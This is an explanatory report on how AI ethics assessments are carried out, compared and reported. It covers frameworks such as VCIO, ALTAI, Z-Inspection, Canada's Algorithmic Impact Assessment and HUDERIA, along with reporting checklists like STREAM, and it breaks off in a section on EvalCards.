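# Reporting standards and evaluation methods for AI ethics assessments

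## What an AI ethics assessment is and what its readers need

An AI ethics assessment is a documented judgement of how far an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated ethical criteria. The criteria usually cover areas such as fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. The system may rank job applicants, set credit limits or help doctors read scans. The judgement may be a letter grade, a pass, a table of scores or a long prose report.

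AI ethics assessments followed a wave of guidelines setting out the principles AI should follow. Organisations had published well over a hundred of these guidelines by the time of the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), and nearly all listed much the same values. But agreeing on values did not settle how to apply them. Hardly anyone objects to the demand that algorithms should not discriminate, but, as the group observed, people disagree about what counts as discrimination and how to check for it.

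### The main forms

The simplest form is the self-assessment questionnaire, which a developer or user fills in about its own system. One example is the European Commission's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 34 papers on evaluation methods and found that the field relies mainly on self-assessment. It noted that questionnaires can cover many principles at once but take a long time to complete, and that a company may know too little about data from outside sources to answer properly.

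An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect and how, usually prepared by its developer or user. The AI Ethics Impact Group proposed assessing impact on two axes, how severe the harm could be and how far people depend on the decision. The second depends on whether a human can intervene between the machine's output and the outcome, whether people can switch to an alternative and whether they can contest the result. The same recommendation algorithm rates low on both axes when it picks clothing advertisements and high when it governs access to medicines.

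An audit is an examination against stated criteria, with evidence that others can check. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system. An auditor may examine the rationale behind decisions (a functionality audit), read the source code (a code audit) or study the effects of the outputs (an impact audit). For example, an auditor could carry out a small impact audit by sending a hiring system pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores.

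The principles are an input to the audit and can come from the OECD, the European Union or the company itself, provided that they are coherent and justifiable. Mökander and colleagues therefore accept that an audit is not morally good in itself and cannot guarantee good outcomes. It does demand more than a published code of conduct, because the organisation has to demonstrate that it keeps to its principles. Mökander and colleagues also confine the term to what an organisation ought to do beyond obeying the law.

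A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. For example, one automated method in McCormack and Bendechache's review scores a language model's gender bias using differences in the likelihood it assigns to sentences.

Certification results in an official document in which a third party attests to a status or level of achievement. An audit can provide the basis for a certificate, but a company can also audit itself and keep the result private. The engineering association IEEE runs one certification scheme, CertifAIEd, which evaluates products against ethical criteria. These forms of assessment overlap in practice, since an auditor may use a benchmark and a certifier may begin with the vendor's own questionnaire.

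### From a value to a rating

Every form of assessment has to turn a word like "transparency" into something an assessor can look up. In 2020 the AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, described how to do this in four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO). A value is a general concern that should guide action. Criteria define when a system fulfils or violates the value. An assessor usually cannot see directly whether a system meets a criterion, so indicators serve as signs of whether it does. In the group's tables, the indicators are questions and the observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst.

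Every step on this route involves a choice that cannot be deduced. The group used an example from the philosopher Christoph Hubig, one of its members, about the water quality of a lake. People who drink from the lake judge its water by a different criterion from people who fish in it, who care whether the water sustains the food chain of the fish. A low phosphate level suits the drinkers better than it suits the fish. Choosing a criterion or an indicator therefore means taking a moral position, and the group wanted the people concerned to negotiate these choices at every level. A further problem is construct validity, which is whether the chosen indicators capture the value.

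The group called its 2020 tables a work in progress, not detailed enough for direct use. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, turned them into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, with grades from A (best) to G for every indicator. Suppose that an assessor applies it to an invented product that ranks CVs for employers. The value is transparency, which the specification divides into four criteria: documentation of the data sets, documentation of the system's operation, intelligibility, and access for outsiders. Two of the four might come out like this:

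| Criterion | Indicator | What the assessor finds | Grade (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data documentation | Did the developer document the data's origin? | Structured datasheets with some details missing | B (1) |
| Data documentation | Did the developer analyse and document the data's characteristics? | Structured information that omits some required characteristics | C (2) |
| Intelligibility | Did the developer choose the most intelligible model that can do the job? | Yes, with a documented justification | A (0) |
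| Intelligibility | How explainable is the system? | Only experts can use the explanations, after the event | D (3) |
| Intelligibility | Does the interface inform users adequately? | Yes, on the basis of feedback from specific users | B (1) |
| Intelligibility | Do the explanations inform affected people adequately? | No explanation suited to applicants | G (6) |

The assessor averages the scores within each criterion and rounds the result. The data indicators average 1.5, which rounds to 2, a C. The intelligibility indicators average 2.5, which rounds to 3, a D. If documentation of the system's operation gets a B and access for outsiders a C, the four criteria score 2, 3, 1 and 2. These average 2, so the product gets a C for transparency.

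A rejected applicant might find that C surprising, since the product offers applicants no explanation suited to them. Under the 2020 proposal, the same findings could have led to a much lower grade. The group had considered averaging the indicators, as schools do with marks, so that a good one can make up for a bad one. It instead recommended the method used for water-quality ratings, where a bad phosphate level lowers the grade whatever the salt level is. It reasoned that every indicator is a necessary condition, since checking for bias is useless if the developer then does nothing about it. If each grade required every indicator to reach it, the CV product would get a G. The 2022 specification kept this logic only for certain "negative anchor" indicators, where a G pulls down the whole criterion. None of the six indicators in the table is a negative anchor, so the product's grade can be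 C or G depending on which rule is used to combine them.

The group had hoped such grades would appear on a label modelled on the energy-efficiency label, with one letter for each of six values. In November 2024 the IEEE Standards Association (2024) announced a joint specification that merged the VDE document with the CertifAIEd criteria and a third framework, Positive AI. At that point the association was still inviting partners to help develop an "AI Trust label". The specification went to an IEEE working group, which approved the first version of a draft standard on 22 April 2026.

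The model is now used in a voluntary German quality standard, which the federal initiative MISSION KI published in November 2025 for systems below the high-risk threshold of the EU's AI Act. According to the OECD's *MISSION KI* entry in its catalogue of tools, a company first determines how much protection each criterion needs in the intended use. It then grades its system from A to D, and passes only if every criterion reaches the grade that the need implies; a high need requires an A. The standard thus brings back minimum requirements, one level higher up than in the 2020 proposal. VDE was advertising help with such evaluations by February 2026 (*Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems*, 2026), though the OECD entry lists no use cases so far.

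### Three questions behind one grade

A reader has to ask whether the system is ethical, whether the assessors did their work well, and whether they reported it well. The answers can differ, so a C for transparency does not necessarily describe the product.

A grade cannot show whether a system is ethical, because that depends on how the system is used. The AI Ethics Impact Group gave the example of software that estimates a convict's risk of reoffending. The software would carry the same label whether it was used in a parole hearing or to plan for life after release, but the grade it ought to have depends on the use. The MISSION KI procedure takes the use into account, but a pass still means only that the documented measures appear appropriate to the identified needs. It does not quantify the remaining risk.

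Assessors with a sound method use suitable indicators, enough evidence, and tests that another assessor could run with the same result. The quality of the reporting depends on whether the published document contains what a reader needs to interpret, check or repeat the work.

Suppose now that the CV product does treat men and women alike. A consultant tests it on 40 old applications, all from one office and nearly all from men, and declares it fair. The consultant's report gives the sample, the office, the software version, the test and the fee. The system is fair to men and women, the assessment is poor, and the report is good. Without those details, a careful reader could not tell that the verdict deserves almost no weight.

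Then the vendor releases an update that marks applicants down for career breaks, which disadvantages women more than men. A university team tests the new version on 20,000 matched applications from 30 employers and finds the fault. The vendor publishes only the line "independently assessed for fairness, grade C" on its website. The assessment is excellent, but the report is nearly useless because an outsider can't tell the team's work from the consultant's.

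People may also disbelieve a good report. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, distinguish a system's trustworthiness from trust, which is a person's subjective estimate of that trustworthiness. People can distrust a sound system or rely too much on a bad one, depending on their prior beliefs, how well they handle numbers and what they see the system do. Zhu and colleagues therefore want developers to fit the evidence to its audience so that people's estimates become more accurate, which for some systems would mean less trust.

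### Who reads assessments, and to decide what

Buyers have to decide which product to purchase, if any. The AI Ethics Impact Group imagined procurement departments filtering catalogues by ethics grade, and VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), the press release that introduced the MISSION KI standard, offers public purchasers the prospect of structured comparison. A buyer needs results for competing products on the same scale, and those results must apply to the versions on sale. Under the MISSION KI standard, a result lapses if the system's purpose changes, outside conditions shift materially, or the developer modifies the system significantly.

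Regulators decide whether a system may be used, and on what terms. The 2020 proposal sorted uses into five classes, from class 0, which needs no rating, to class 4, where the regulator should forbid AI. For the classes in between, a regulator might require at least a B on every value. This threshold is fair to vendors only if a B takes the same effort from all of them, and a regulator can defend it in a dispute only if evidence supports the rating.

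The people a system affects may have no choice about its use. A job applicant, for example, does not choose the employer's software, unlike the consumers the AI Ethics Impact Group pictured comparing labels. The applicant can decide whether to accept a rejection, ask for an explanation or challenge it. For that decision, a grade is less useful than knowing what the assessors tested, on whom, and who is responsible for the result. One document will rarely serve everyone. McCormack and Bendechache report that engineers, legal experts and users need different levels of transparency, and that experts and laypeople differ over what is fair.

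Researchers need the full method and, where possible, the data to decide whether to rely on a finding, repeat it or dispute it. Hauschke and Hildebrandt's specification allows confidentiality agreements here, provided they do not stop anyone from publishing conclusions drawn from the analysis.

Two results are comparable when a difference between them reflects the systems and not how the assessors worked. Buyers and regulators can do little with results that are not comparable, and the CV product's C and G are not. The AI Ethics Impact Group thought that requirements on the system make comparison easier than requirements on the developer's process, which a large company with a well-staffed compliance department might treat as a "fig leaf". It kept both because process requirements work better for values that people dispute or that vary with context.

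A result is credible when someone who took no part in the assessment has good reason to believe it. The assessment needs explicit criteria, supporting evidence that others can check, and a clear statement of who did the work and for whom. Readers may want more assurance when the result is favorable. The AI Ethics Impact Group's initial idea was that manufacturers could declare grades E to G themselves, while grades A to D would require an independent assessment. Results can be comparable without being credible, as when two vendors answer the same questionnaire honestly and by the same rules but publish nothing that would give an outsider reason to believe them. Conversely, a thorough audit that uses its own criteria may be entirely credible but not help a buyer choose between two products.

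## How existing assessment frameworks differ and when their results can be compared

An assessment framework is a set of criteria and a procedure for applying them. Two teams using different frameworks can examine the same system and write reports with almost nothing in common. One report may give a single number, while the other lists concerns raised by doctors and lawyers. Six frameworks from governments, international bodies and researchers show how much frameworks vary.

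AI HLEG, an expert group that the European Commission set up in 2018, published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* in 2020. The questionnaire covers seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. In *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) report that a second framework, Z-Inspection, began when computer scientists tried to apply the same requirements to a real system. The computer scientists could judge the system's technology but didn't know enough about its field or about ethics to go further, so they brought in people with that knowledge.

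Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is mandatory for federal departments that automate administrative decisions. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (last updated May 2026), departments fill in an online questionnaire and software converts their answers into an impact level. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for government officials who buy AI systems. They can answer some questions themselves and send others to bidders.

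The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is non-binding guidance on risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the first supporting materials a year later. The materials on consulting affected people had not yet been published when the April 2026 edition appeared. ISO/IEC 42005, from the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025), covers similar topics. It is guidance for organisations that develop or use AI, so it does not lead to a certificate by itself.

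| Framework | Object assessed | Life-cycle stage | Assessor | Evidence required | Scale | Results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | An AI system | Any, from development to use | The organisation's own mixed team | The team's answers, with no outside validation | Questions without points | No duty to publish |
| Z-Inspection | An AI system in its setting | Any, from design to decommissioning | Volunteer experts, with the system's owners | Specific claims and proof of them | A list of issues and tensions | Several cases, in journals |
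| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A project to automate a decision | Start of design, again before launch, then on a schedule | The department, plus expert reviewers from Level II up | 106 answers, with documents on request | Points, then Levels I to IV | Yes, mandatory |
| UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment | An AI project, usually a purchase | Before, during and after procurement | The procurement team, with suppliers | Written answers with reasons | Four-step ratings of each impact | Encouraged |
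| HUDERIA | An AI system and its context | Whole life cycle | The project team, public or private | Project documents, research and, where appropriate, consultation | Four risk variables; users decide how to rate them | Suggested |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | An AI system and its foreseeable uses | The organisation decides | The organisation | Documents on the system, data, models, setting and affected people | The organisation sets it | The organisation records and reports them |

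Two assessments with the same name in the left-hand column may still not be comparable. AI HLEG lets organisations pick the ALTAI questions that suit their system and add their own. This flexibility is sensible, since Vetter and colleagues found many of the security questions irrelevant to medical devices with no internet connection, and the accessibility questions less useful for tools that only a few specialists would operate. But if one hospital skips the security questions and another skips the accessibility questions, their completed lists cover different topics.

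HUDERIA allows even more freedom. Its users may change the order of its four elements (context analysis, consultation, impact assessment and a mitigation plan) or use only some of them. They consider each possible harm's scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability. The Council of Europe suggests that users could combine these four factors through calculation, a matrix or written rules, and leaves the choice to them.

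UNESCO draws on the same human rights tradition but defines each level of severity. A harm that temporarily degrades people's dignity is "serious", one that does so significantly and enduringly is "critical", and one that takes lives is "catastrophic". These definitions leave less room for disagreement, but UNESCO accepts that severity is still relative and depends partly on the project team's judgement.

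### Z-Inspection, a judgement by discussion

Z-Inspection has three phases, called set-up, assess and resolve, and involves no calculations. Vetter and colleagues, who developed it, had used it on four healthcare AI systems and one that monitors heather fields from satellite images.

During set-up, the team establishes who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results and whether anyone has a conflict of interest. In one case the product was already on sale, and the team decided that its developers had too much at stake to take part. The team also sets the scope of the assessment, which includes the people and institutions around the software. Vetter and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 members, among them technical and legal experts, ethicists, specialists in the field and people who will use the system.

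The assess phase begins with workshops in which the owners present their system. The team then writes scenarios of its use, describing who is involved, what they expect and what could go wrong. Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control the account of how their system would affect people. The team therefore asks for "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for evidence to support them.

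Next, groups of specialists such as radiologists or lawyers write separate reports on the problems they see, so that one group's view does not bias another's. A catalogue of common tensions, such as accuracy against fairness or privacy against transparency, helps members without training in ethics explain why a technical fault matters. The team also agrees on which of three kinds of conflict each tension is. In a true dilemma, the owner has to give something up. A dilemma in practice comes from current limits, often technical, that more data or testing might ease. In a false dilemma, some option satisfies both sides.

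Up to this point everyone has used their own vocabulary. The team now maps each issue to the seven requirements. The assessors of one system, which scored lung damage in Covid-19 patients, recorded that it was hard to trace how an image led to a score. They placed this issue under three requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, and transparency.

In the same case, more than 40 experts found more than 50 issues, but different groups filed similar issues under very different requirements. The members who merged the lists had to use language software to find the overlaps before they could agree on a final version. Vetter and colleagues consider this variety a strength because each profession brings out a different side of a problem, but it also makes systems harder to compare. If one system has ten entries under transparency and another has four, the difference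 may come from the systems, the size of the teams, or the professions of the people who did the mapping.

In the resolve phase, the team makes recommendations to the owner. An owner facing a true dilemma should state openly which side it has favoured and why. For a dilemma in practice, the team may advise collecting more data, and for a false dilemma, taking the option that avoids the conflict. The recommendations are not binding, and Vetter and colleagues describe getting owners to act on them as an open problem. Too few of their volunteers were also qualified to carry out code reviews or simulated attacks.

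The method is good at keeping disagreements visible, whereas averaging experts' opinions would hide them. Experts assessing a tool for detecting skin cancer held two opposing but defensible views, and the open discussion led the tool's owners to refine its main goal.

### Canada's questionnaire, a judgement by points

A Canadian department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps it has taken to manage that risk. The points from the risk questions add up to the raw impact score, which has a maximum of 169, with up to 55 points for data, 52 for impact, and 62 for the project, system, algorithm and type of decision combined. The mitigation questions yield up to 77 points.

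If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level: I up to 25%, II up to 50%, III up to 75% and IV above that. The level determines some of the safeguards the department must put in place, including the type of expert review and how far humans must take part in decisions.

Suppose a system for benefit claims has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of 169 and therefore Level III. With 61 mitigation points (79%), it stays at Level III. With 62 (81%), it qualifies for the deduction, which lowers its score to 76.5 (45%) and puts it at Level II. The extra point could come from a single question about, say, audit trails. A department whose system scores just above a boundary therefore has a reason to look for another point, which may be good if the department adds a real safeguard,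 but less so if it just answers a question generously.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is strict on mitigation questions, where the department gets the least credit, but lenient on risk questions. A department that knows little about its system can therefore end up with a lower level than one that has investigated its faults.

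Expert reviewers can catch this. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), they first check the answers against the available information, and continue only after the department has dealt with any discrepancy that calls for an update. However, peer review is required only from Level II, so a project rated Level I because nobody knew the answers does not have to undergo this check.

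Canadian government departments must publish their final results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system used in handling claims give a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and Level I, with no peer review or notice to clients required. To compare that raw score with another department's, a reader needs to know which version of the questionnaire each department used. The OECD's catalogue entry *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a version with 14 fewer risk questions and 7 fewer mitigation questions than the current one. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has entries for all thirteen sections of the form, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the scoring algorithm has also changed.

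### What the wider field covers

*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks, and the Implementation Chasms* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger collection, the OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. On 17 July 2025 the catalogue held 938 tools, ranging from software libraries to checklists and training courses. Of these, 24 were trust or quality marks, which label or certify AI that meets certain criteria.

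Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. Most of the marks applied when developers test a finished model or when it is in use, and far fewer to planning, design or data collection. Papademas and colleagues worry that by the testing stage or later, a flaw in the data may be too expensive to fix.

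This pattern differs from the frameworks in the table, several of which start at the design stage. A vendor could hold an early impact assessment and a late quality mark for the same product, but the two would have little in common to compare.

Papademas and colleagues adopted the OECD's labels without recoding the entries, so their counts depend on how the OECD labelled tools as well as which ones it included. The labelling matters most for the gap between transparency and explainability. People often use the two words for overlapping things, so some of the missing explainability tools may be in the catalogue under transparency. The finding about life-cycle stages rests on only 24 marks. The counts also cannot show whether the tools work, or whether a field with few tools needs more.

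### Whether the form shapes the findings

Two assessments of identical systems can differ if the choice of framework influences what assessors notice. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) offers early evidence of this influence. Johnson and Heidari ran an 80-minute online class with 38 students from a university AI ethics course. The students worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and one or two user representatives. Each team completed one of three impact assessments: Canada's, the US government's Chief Information Officers Council's or Microsoft's.

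The imagined product was an AI model that could hold realistic video conversations. Half the teams assessed it as a general-purpose product, the other half as a tool for screening job candidates. Students filled in a questionnaire before and after the exercise.

Half of the participants changed their minds about which value was most urgent. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. These shifts are small, and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. They also had no comparison group that only discussed the product for the same length of time, so discussion alone might have had the same effect.

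Five students who had used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping among their main concerns afterwards, and no other students did. Several who had used the US government form mentioned the effect on children. Each form had a prompt on the subject its users raised, so the prompts may have directed their attention. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the five students could have come from as few as two teams.

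The students also complained about the forms. Some thought the yes-or-no questions were too crude, while others thought answers to the open questions depended too much on who gave them. Several who used the Canadian form could not work out how their answers produced the score. Students with the general-purpose product struggled with all three forms because they could not say what the system would be used for. The students worked from a one-paragraph description, so professionals with a real product might have done better.

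### What has to match

Two results are comparable only if the assessments match in five respects: the construct, the unit, the evidence, the scale and the aggregation.

A construct is an abstract property, such as fairness, that assessors can measure only through indicators. If one assessor calls a hiring product fair because it shortlists men and women at the same rate, and another calls a rival product fair because it makes equally few mistakes about both, they are judging different properties. The Canadian levels are even easier to misread. They measure how much harm a project could do, so a carefully run system for deciding asylum claims might get Level IV and a carelessly run one for booking meeting rooms Level I. Someone who read the levels as grades for ethical quality would wrongly rank the booking system above the asylum system.

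The unit of assessment can be a model, a product built on it, one employer's use of that product, or the employer itself. In Johnson and Heidari's class, both groups assessed the same underlying model, but one saw it as a recruiter and the other as a general-purpose product. More of the first group chose fairness as the most urgent value, while the second was much more likely to choose safety or human autonomy. A result for a model therefore does not apply to every product that contains it.

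Evidence matches when the assessors had similar material of similar quality. An ALTAI list contains what an organisation believes about its own system, whereas Z-Inspection requires proof. Evidence also varies with timing, even within one framework. A Canadian department answers from its plans at the start of design, but just before launch it can answer from the system it has built. Even with benchmarks, different organisations sometimes report different scores for the same model on the same test.

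Two assessments use matching scales when the same mark means the same thing in both. A "high" rating is favorable for remediability in UNESCO's assessment, where it means that people can easily recover from a harm, but unfavorable for likelihood. A strict assessor may give a 0.4 where a lenient one gives a 0.6. Revising a questionnaire can also shift the scale without anyone noticing, as the Canadian example shows.

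An aggregation rule combines several results into one. The CV-ranking product described earlier got a C for transparency under one rule and a G under another, even though the findings were identical. Changing the weights can also change the grade.

Some comparisons do not require all five conditions to hold for the whole document. If two otherwise different audits contain the same fairness test, run on similar data, a reader can compare those two results and ignore the rest. Comparable results can still be wrong, for example when two products are evaluated with the same flawed test.

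### One score or several

Suppose that all the conditions hold except the last, and that two systems have these scores, where 1 is best:

| | Fairness | Transparency | Privacy | Overall, weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Overall, weights 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.575 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

To get the overall score, the assessor multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. With half the weight on fairness, A gets 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.70 and scores higher than B. With the same systems and tests but half the weight on transparency, A gets 0.225 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.575 and scores clearly lower than B.

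A leads by 0.3 on fairness, B leads by 0.4 on transparency, and they tie on privacy, so A ranks first only if the weight on fairness is more than four-thirds of the weight on transparency. Equal weights, which may seem neutral, put B ahead by 0.667 to 0.633.

Even this result depends on how the assessor set the scales. Suppose no product on the market scores below 0.5 for fairness, and the assessor rescales the scores so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1. A's fairness score is now 0.8 and B's is 0.2. With equal weights, A wins by 0.60 to 0.53. Weights set how much a step on one scale counts relative to a step on another, so they mean little until someone has defined what a step on each scale represents.

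There are still reasons to publish overall scores. People have to choose between options, and a buyer who picks one after looking at three separate scores has weighted them, perhaps without realising it and perhaps differently from last week. If the weights are published, people can at least object to them. A single result also makes it possible to treat many cases alike. Canadian departments, for example, need to know which safeguards apply to them, and 106 separate answers would not settle that. Separate scores also let a vendor advertise the best one and keep quiet about the others.

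The last problem can be solved simply by making vendors publish the whole set. The argument about openness is stronger, though it assumes that people can follow the calculation. Canada developed its tool in the open and lets anyone reuse it, but some of Johnson and Heidari's students still could not interpret the number on their screen.

One argument for a profile, meaning a separate score for each value, is that weights are moral judgements. They determine how much unfairness a gain in transparency can offset, and a job applicant, an employer and a regulator may reasonably disagree about that. Anyone who publishes a single overall score chooses the weights for all of them. An overall score can also hide failures, as System A's 0.70 hides the 0.4 for transparency that its developer ought to fix first. A profile like the one in the table makes that failure easy to see.

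Profiles can still be used to rank some systems. If one system is at least as good as another on every value and better on at least one, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights. When each system leads on some value, as A and B do, neither is clearly better overall, and a single score would hide that.

Adding minimum scores, as the MISSION KI standard does, can stop a single result from hiding failures. With a minimum of 0.5 for each value, A would fail whatever its average. But choosing the minimum is also a moral judgement, and a small difference in score around it can change the result, as it can at the 80% threshold in the Canadian tool.

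Advocates of profiles tend to overlook that the scores in a profile can also depend on weights. The 0.9 for fairness is probably an average over several tests and several groups of people, and someone chose the weights for that average too. A profile uses less weighting than a single overall score, and applies it within each category. To avoid weighting altogether, an assessor would have to publish every finding, and few buyers would read them.

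The two approaches are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Assessors can publish the profile, including the rule behind each score, because they don't know what every reader will use it for. Someone making a particular decision can then choose weights for it, publish them and state how much they would have to change to reverse the result. For example, system A is a better choice than system B only if fairness gets over a third more weight than transparency.

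## What a reporting checklist asks for

A reporting checklist is a list of the facts that a report must state so that readers can interpret, check or repeat the work. Authors can use it while writing, and readers can use it to find what is missing. *Reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence in healthcare research* (Ibrahim, Liu and Denniston, 2021) defines reporting guidelines as structured tools, developed by an explicit method, that specify the minimum information researchers must give about a study.

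A complete report can still describe a bad assessment, as the consultant's did for the CV product. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) accept this limit in their reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. An AI company can comply with it after running a highly flawed test, provided the report contains the information outsiders need to spot the flaws.

### How experts develop a checklist

Checklist developers usually begin with the literature on what existing reports leave out. They turn the gaps into candidate items, ask experts which ones matter, and try the draft on real reports. Many consult the experts using the Delphi method, in which participants rate the items separately, see the group's ratings, and then rate the items again.

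The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) gives the thresholds used to select its items. Expert groups drafted items in five areas, including fairness and safety, and the coalition's wider community rated them in a survey. An item made the list if at least half of respondents rated it "extremely important", or if it was judged so in a later round of discussion. Items that at least 65% rated either "extremely" or "very" important went into a separate document. An item that 45% rated extremely important and everyone else rated very important would miss the main list unless it was added after the discussion.

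Such a vote reflects what the participants value, so it matters who they are. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a checklist for early studies of AI tools that advise clinicians. The checklist came out of a consensus process with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups, according to the review *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. McCaslin and colleagues worked on a smaller scale and without a vote. Three of them separately extended an earlier checklist, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

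They then asked five people to score two recent company reports using a near-final draft, and reworded items in response. A trial this small can reveal some of the items that careful readers would interpret differently, but not all of them.

### From clinical trials to AI

Reporting checklists come from medicine. The CONSORT statement sets the minimum content for reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) extended it to AI in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. Under this extension, CONSORT-AI, trial reports must also include details such as the version of the algorithm and how its output was used in decisions. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, is a similar checklist for studies of prediction models, such as a model that estimates a patient's risk of a stroke.

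These checklists mainly help readers judge whether a tool works. *Ethics methods are required as part of reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, McCradden and Liu, 2022) argues that they should also require researchers to report how they looked for ethical problems and dealt with them. Without that requirement, a medical paper can cover ethics in one line saying that a committee approved the study. Committee approval mostly concerns how the study treats its participants. It does not show whether anyone checked that the tool works equally well on darker skin, or asked who decides when the doctor and the software disagree. If researchers have to name their method, readers can judge whether it could have found such problems.

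A compulsory ethics item may produce stock phrases. Reviewers may also struggle to say what counts as an adequate answer, because ethics has fewer agreed methods than statistics. But readers can at least see stock phrases, whereas they cannot assess a method that a paper never mentions.

Medical checklists now partly meet this demand. DECIDE-AI, which appeared a month after the argument, has an item for any methods researchers used to meet an ethical goal, such as algorithmic fairness, and their reasons for using them. TRIPOD+AI has an item on what researchers did about fairness. The CAIR checklist, written to help clinicians and others read medical AI research, also covers ethical considerations. CONSORT-AI, the oldest of the group, has no item on ethics methods. The fairness items are narrower than the original demand because a team can answer them fully without mentioning consent or a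 patient's chance to object.

Another option is to put ethics in a separate document. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with CARE-AI, which they describe in *An ethics assessment tool for artificial intelligence implementation in healthcare*. Their team included Melissa McCradden, who also co-wrote the 2022 argument. Kameyama, Kodera and Inoue (2024), in *Ethical, legal, and social issues (ELSI) and reporting guidelines of AI research*, note that policies for medical AI research have not yet converged on one approach.

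### What reports on AI tests have to contain

STREAM is the most detailed of the recent instruments for AI evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups, each with a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report scores one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, but it counts as open to independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. Some criteria are alternatives, so all 28 never apply to the same test. For example, 20 apply to a multiple-choice test with a human comparison.

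McCaslin and colleagues expect much of the standard to suit other subjects, and mention cybersecurity. Most of it also suits ethics, with some changes.

The first group of criteria concerns relevance. To meet them, evaluators state the ability under test and the threat, meaning who might misuse the model, by what route, and with what help from it. They also provide a sample question with an answer, the score that would show that the dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they set that threshold before or after the test. In an ethics assessment, the property being tested and the people at risk would replace the threat. The threshold criterion stays the same, because a company that decides what counts as "fair" after seeing its score can choose a definition that it passes.

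The next group covers how the evaluators built and scored the test. It includes the number of questions, the answer format, where the answer key came from, and how it was checked. If people grade the answers, the report describes their qualifications, their instructions, and how far they agreed. If another AI model grades them, the report names the model, gives its instructions, and states whether anyone compared its grades with human ones. These items may matter even more in ethics because, while experts can often settle whether a laboratory protocol would work, graders may disagree about whether a joke is demeaning, and their backgrounds may influence their judgments.

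The report gives the model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and settings under "elicitation", which means the steps testers take to bring out what a model can do. Someone testing for weapons knowledge tries to bypass the safeguards, because they want to see the most dangerous performance a determined attacker could get. Ordinary use usually matters more for fairness, so the report should show that the prompts resemble what real users type and that the safeguards match those of the product.

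The results group requires summary statistics, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions (or a statement that none were tested). In many cases, McCaslin and colleagues want the maximum score reported as well as the average, because a single dangerous answer can do great harm. For fairness, the closest equivalent to the maximum score is the result for the worst-treated group.

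A score also needs something to compare it with, preferably the performance of human experts. A report without a human comparison has to explain why and offer another reference point. A fairness test of a hiring system could use human recruiters' decisions on the same applications, but recruiters can discriminate too, so doing better than them would not show that the system is fair.

The last group covers interpretation: the overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how the model might perform in the coming months, how long the responsible team had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements. All of these items would be just as useful in an ethics assessment.

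### One test, one model or one benchmark

STREAM covers individual tests in depth, which makes a report long when a model has been through fifty of them. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) instead propose a short card for each general-purpose model in *EvalCards*. They reviewed 68 papers and sorted the complaints about evaluation reports into three areas: other people cannot reproduce the results, cannot find or understand them, or cannot hold anyone responsible for them.

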